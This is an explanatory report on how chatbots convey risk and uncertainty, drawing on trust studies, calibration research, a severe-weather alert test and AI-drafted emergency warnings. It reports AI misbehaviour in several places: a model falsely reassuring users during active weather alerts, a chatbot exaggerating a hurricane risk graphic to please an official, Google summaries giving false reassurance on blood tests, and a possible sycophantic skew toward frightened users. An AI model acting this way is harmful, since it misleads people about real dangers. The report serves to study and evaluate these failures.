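Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear that mentioning it will make people trust them less. In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text containing one statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the estimate (1,484,000). Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.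 The table gives their average ratings.

| Version of the text | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| With a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| With a sentence about uncertainty | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

In four experiments with 4,249 people, expressing uncertainty as a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while expressing it in a sentence lowered trust by 0.55. A range had no clear effect on trust in the source. In a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers, a range made the unemployment rate seem less certain without reducing trust in the figure. Uncertainty didn't noticeably change people's mood in any of the experiments, although most of the topics were not hazards.

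Van der Bles and colleagues point out that lower trust in an uncertain number is also a reasonable response. The sentence may have lowered trust more partly because it was vague. A reader who learns that a number "could be somewhat higher or lower" can't tell whether the error is likely to be 1% or 50%.

The researchers also found that writing "an estimated 116,000" instead of "116,000" had no effect on how certain the figure seemed, so this very common hedge probably doesn't convey uncertainty. Halving or doubling the width of the range didn't reliably change how uncertain people found the number either. They noticed that there was a range but not what it implied, which a chatbot could explain. For example, one of the texts gave a fall in unemployment of between 17,000 and 215,000, and a chatbot could add that unemployment may have fallen a lot or hardly at all.

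*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a later study of COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people, similarly found that giving a range may slightly lower trust in the number but not in its source. Older studies of environmental health risks were less encouraging. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that 25 to 49% of people in those studies saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. In focus groups about breast screening, a graph with a margin of error confused less educated women and reduced their trust.

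A range wouldn't help with aspartame, because the uncertainty is about whether there is any effect. A chatbot has to describe that in words, and models are uneven at choosing them. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models lists of 100 probabilities, each presented as a computer forecast of a flood or a cancer. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. They were scored from 0 to 1 on whether stronger phrases went with higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and the other models, most of them small, did worse on both. The smaller models also tended to overstate the likelihood.

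The score for certainty is probably too harsh. Even the least certain forecasts in the experiment were fairly precise. For a likelihood of around 45%, most of the values lay between about 32% and 59%. Models lost points for not using the whole scale, even though "completely uncertain" would not have described any of these forecasts well. With a different measure of uncertainty, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

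*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models use their own confidence words inconsistently. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* that patients also differ widely in what they take "rare" or "common" to mean, and that their interpretations depart from official European definitions. Putting a number beside the word would solve both problems. But Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious, so models may be less likely to give a number to the people who most need one.

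### Matching confidence to accuracy

A model's confidence in its answers also varies, and users normally can't see it. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can measure it as the probability the model assigns to the option it picks. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the judgments of 301 people, who saw answers that three older models had given to exam and trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

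The models' internal confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 75 to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

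Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People judged a model's accuracy much better when the phrase matched its internal confidence. The researchers found this afterwards by selecting only the ratings where the two happened to match, so nobody used a chatbot that adjusted its wording to its confidence. People had a better idea of when the model was likely to be wrong, but they didn't know the right answers themselves, and their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve.

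A model's confidence in its answer is different from the strength of the evidence about a hazard. A model can be almost certain, and right, that IARC found only limited evidence on aspartame. If a developer trained it to sound as confident as it is, it might say "I am sure" in a sentence about weak evidence, and a hurried reader could remember only the certainty. The wording has to separate confidence from evidence, as in "the evidence is weak, and the agencies agree on that". Length is another problem, because the calibrated aspartame answer is more than twice as long as either of the others and might convince people for that reason alone.

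Models aren't always overconfident. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that models' explanations of COVID-19 information expressed slightly less certainty than people's and were harder to read. Training a model to hedge more in every answer would make explanations like these worse.

### What to do, and how old the information is

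Companies often deal with uncertainty by printing "AI can make mistakes" under every answer. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested more informative warnings with 500 people. Some saw only the disclaimer, while others first read cards about the risks of using AI, either in general or for health, some of which explained how these risks arise. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health versions lowered it further. Overall, the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, though confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among those who dislike analytical thinking.

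Frightening messages work better when they also explain how to respond to the danger, according to an analysis of 127 papers cited by Zhou and colleagues. An answer about radon should therefore explain how to test a house for it. Such advice may also reduce dread, because people learn that they can control the hazard. An answer about aspartame should say that two cans are fine and that cutting down is easy for anyone who wants to.

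An answer should also show the date of its information, because some findings become public before others. According to IARC and JECFA, IARC's experts met to review aspartame from 6 to 13 June 2023, and JECFA's met from 27 June to 6 July. Reuters reported IARC's coming decision on 29 June, about two weeks before the official release and while JECFA was still meeting. A chatbot that searched the web that weekend could have found the cancer label but not JECFA's decision on the intake limit. The best answer at that point would have said that the label came from a leak, that a review of the safe amount was due in July, and that the existing limit applied until then.

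People also need to know when a danger has passed. *Are we safe yet* notes that American authorities rarely follow an emergency alert with a message that the hazard is over. When they do, they often write that the alert "has expired", which doesn't necessarily mean the hazard is over. A chatbot with current information could tell people whether they can go home.

### Official warnings in an emergency

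*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested how a model responds to people while an official warning is in force. Over four days in October 2026, a program recorded National Weather Service alerts and the current weather for 61 US cities. Fadurudeen then replayed 69 situations with an active alert and 32 without one to Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the table, false reassurance means that the model's response described conditions as calm or unthreatening during an alert.

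| What the model had | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet day | Moderate or stronger alarm on a quiet day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current weather only | 38% | 97% | 47% |
| Current weather and an instruction to admit that it can't see alerts | 45% | 100% | 47% |
| Alerts, with brief instructions | 0% | 88% | 3% |
| Alerts, with the assistant's full instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

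Without the alerts, the model understated the risk in dangerous weather and overstated it in good weather. Telling it to acknowledge the missing information didn't help. It did so in 12 of 69 answers, but in 31 others (45%) it still described the situation as calm. The rate without the instruction was 38%, and the difference could be chance.

Access to the alerts eliminated false reassurance but not needless worry. Fadurudeen added one sentence to the brief instructions, telling the model to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency. This reduced alarm on quiet days from 88% to 31%. Removing the same sentence from the full instructions made almost no difference, so something else in them was also limiting alarm.

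This was a small study of one model, and the person who built the assistant also graded the answers. Fadurudeen first found false reassurance in 9% of the full system's answers, then wrote more detailed categories that reduced the rate to zero. The recordings include no tornadoes or hurricanes. But these problems can't explain such a large gap between the results with and without alerts. Live alerts might also have prevented Grok's error during the tsunami warning in Hawaii.

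Deferring to official warnings also takes some care. Ten of the cases Fadurudeen initially collected were tsunami warnings, and all ten were tests of the warning system. The assistant had no filter for tests, so it could have caused someone to flee when there was no tsunami.

### Emergency alerts written by AI

Some officials already use chatbots to write warnings. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026), an article in the environmental magazine Grist, describes a case from October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the US Gulf Coast. A county emergency manager in Alabama wanted local people to pay attention to the danger and asked a chatbot for a graphic of where high winds might strike. The chatbot amplified the risk at the well-meaning manager's request, and the manager published the inaccurate graphic.

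Most American emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, but experts told Bittle that its use is probably widespread anyway. Officials have reason to want help writing warnings, since they tend to use jargon and leave out information they assume people know. Researchers are building training material for AI-written warnings. *CrisiText* (2025) contains pairs of good and bad warnings about attacks, explosions and hurricanes. Human and AI judges compared them using instructions from the US emergency agency FEMA.

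People seem to trust a warning less if they think it came from AI. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 people in China, who trusted government warnings more than AI ones. When both gave the same warning, trust and the intention to take precautions rose further. When the warnings conflicted, people imagined how much they would regret ignoring the more serious one and tended to follow it. Similarly, *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content*, from the University of Kansas, reports that readers found a press release about a company crisis over a tainted product more credible if its label named a human author.

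Both results concern what readers believed about the author, not the quality of the writing. An agency that sends a chatbot's draft under its own name would presumably keep the public's trust, but would lose some if the draft was wrong. It could lose more if it admitted that AI wrote the message. *To run or not to run*, an experiment on disaster alerts with 420 people, cites earlier research in which people judged AI's failures more harshly than human errors when the stakes were high.

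AI could help most where agencies now send people nothing they can read. Texas Connect, a University of Texas publication, describes a project in Austin that surveyed speakers of Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese and Korean about emergencies and AI. The team then ran emergency-preparedness adverts on Facebook, some written by humans and some by AI, and counted clicks, comments and likes. Those counts show which adverts attracted attention, but not whether people understood them or prepared for an emergency.

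### Developers' rules and changes

Some of the rules that developers publish for their models apply to communicating risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under the Spec, the model should mention uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. On disputed questions, the model should describe the main views fairly and give more weight to facts with strong evidence. Under this last rule, a chatbot shouldn't give equal space to the fear that aspartame causes cancer and to JECFA's conclusion.

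Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should follow the evidence even where this contradicts official scientific or government bodies. When someone's life is at risk, it should always refer the person to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if a business using the model has instructed otherwise. The rule about evidence is sensible for a question about sweeteners, but it would be dangerous during a tsunami warning if the model overrated its own reading of the evidence.

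Rules of this kind don't guarantee how a chatbot will behave. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT-5 to state uncertainty, but in the study by Peters and colleagues, it still generated an argument that hedging can weaken the message.

Companies have also changed their products after complaints. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that Google's AI summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for differences such as age and sex, so a seriously ill person could wrongly think their result was normal. Google removed the summaries for some of these searches, but slightly reworded searches still produced them. Removing a summary quickly stops the false reassurance and leaves people with ordinary links, but it doesn't prevent the same problem in answers to similar questions. Developers could fix this more generally by requiring summaries to mention what a normal range depends on.

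### When good rules conflict

The calibrated aspartame answer is reassuring, but it could turn out to be wrong. If better studies confirm a link with liver cancer, chatbots will have told millions of people that they didn't need to stop consuming aspartame. The answer would still have been reasonable given the evidence in 2026, but the possibility of error is a reason to include the sentence about further studies, even though some readers will find it unsettling.

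Caveats can do harm when time is short. A chatbot could truthfully begin an answer about a tsunami with the uncertainty in the forecast, the wide variation between beaches and the many warnings that end without damage, but a person on the shore might stop reading before the advice to leave. The chatbot should give that advice first and the caveats afterwards, or once the person is on higher ground.

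How much evidence someone needs before acting depends on how bad each mistake would be. If leaving the beach means a loss of *C*, and staying when a dangerous wave comes means a loss of *L*, leaving is worthwhile when the probability of the wave is greater than *C*/*L*. If staying when the wave comes would be 1,000 times as bad as wasting an evening, a chance of more than 1 in 1,000 is enough reason to leave, so telling someone that the wave probably won't come can be accurate and still be terrible advice.

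Official sources can also be wrong. In March 2020, the WHO stated as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it later changed its position. A chatbot that only repeated the WHO would have passed on false reassurance for months, but one that could overrule it might have spread worse ideas. For physical dangers, a reasonable compromise is that a chatbot should never cancel or play down an official warning on its own, but may report good evidence that a danger is greater than officials have said. This rule would cause some false alarms. It would also be a bad rule for banks, because an unfounded warning can itself cause a bank to fail.

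### Who decides how much concern is right

A developer who trains a chatbot to convey the "right" amount of worry is choosing that amount for hundreds of millions of people. One could argue that a chatbot should supply the figures and let users decide how worried to be. People differ in how much they value a diet cola and how much they fear cancer, and they know their own preferences at least as well as any company or committee does. Experts also make value judgements when they choose the safety margin for an intake limit, which they commonly set at about a hundredth of the dose that caused no harm in animals. The US Food and Drug Administration allows 50 mg of aspartame per kg of body weight a day, rather than 40 mg, which for a 70 kg adult means about 12 to 17 cans.

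A chatbot can't supply figures without influencing how people feel, because it has to decide which fact comes first, what to leave out and whether to mention that one in six people dies of cancer. All three aspartame answers leave the choice to the woman, but they would probably lead her to different decisions. She also asked for advice. If the chatbot only listed figures and told her to make up her own mind, she might well base her decision on the headline that frightened her.

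The two views can be combined by dividing responsibility between developers and users. Developers are responsible for what the chatbot says about the figures, their certainty and whether they apply to the person asking. Users are responsible for how they act on that information, and a chatbot can help by making its advice conditional. It could tell the woman that she can keep drinking the cola if she enjoys it, or simply switch to water if she would rather avoid even an unproven risk. In an emergency there may be no time for conditional advice, and a chatbot should tell people to follow the warning. Developers could also publish the standard they use so that outsiders can dispute it.

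### A test that a developer could run

To test whether a chatbot meets such a standard, a developer could start with about 100 hazards, half of which people tend to fear too much and half too little. Independent experts would record the best estimate and its range for each hazard before anyone saw the chatbot's answers. The developer would save the web pages that the chatbot can retrieve, as Fadurudeen saved the weather alerts, so that it can run the same test on later models. The test should include real emergencies with an active warning as well as questions from days with no emergency.

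Scripted users would ask the chatbot about each hazard in a calm, a frightened and a dismissive tone. They would repeat each version several times and continue each conversation for at least five messages. If the chatbot gave frightened users higher risk figures than calm ones for the same hazard, the difference would measure its sycophancy. Researchers would then randomly assign real people to talk with the chatbot, read a news article, read an official page or get no information.

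| What to measure | How | Reference point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness of the answer | Raters look for lost caveats and added alarm | The source pages |
| Belief about the risk | People state how many in 10,000 they expect to be harmed | Best expert estimate |
| Certainty | People give the lowest and highest number they find plausible | The experts' range |
| Worry | A rating from 0 to 100 | People who read the article, the official page or nothing |
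| Action | What people plan to do, and what they have done a month later | Official advice |

Developers should measure errors in users' beliefs as ratios. If the true figure is 10 in 10,000, an answer of 100 is ten times too high and an answer of 1 is ten times too low. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, these errors are +1 and −1. If half the users made each error, the average would be 0 and the chatbot would look perfect, so developers should also report the average size of the errors regardless of direction, which is 1 in this example.

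The developer can check whether people who talked with the chatbot worry more about larger risks than smaller ones, and whether their ranking of risks is closer to the experts' than that of people who read the news. This comparison is possible even though nobody can specify the correct amount of worry about radon or aspartame, and even if some people are more anxious than others about everything. Aspartame has no risk estimate to compare with, so the test could ask people how many cans of diet soda a day the intake limit allows for their weight, and how strong the evidence of a link with cancer is.

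The weather study also shows how such a test can go wrong. In a pilot with 16 cases, telling the model to admit its blind spot seemed to eliminate false reassurance, but the rate in the full study was 45%. An automatic scoring program missed 53 of the 57 false reassurances that Fadurudeen found by reading the answers. A developer should set the definitions in advance, have at least two people grade a large sample by hand, and use automatic scores only where they agree with the graders. The model's answers in the weather study cost about $7, so a developer could afford to run the scripted part before every release and run the part with human participants only before major ones.
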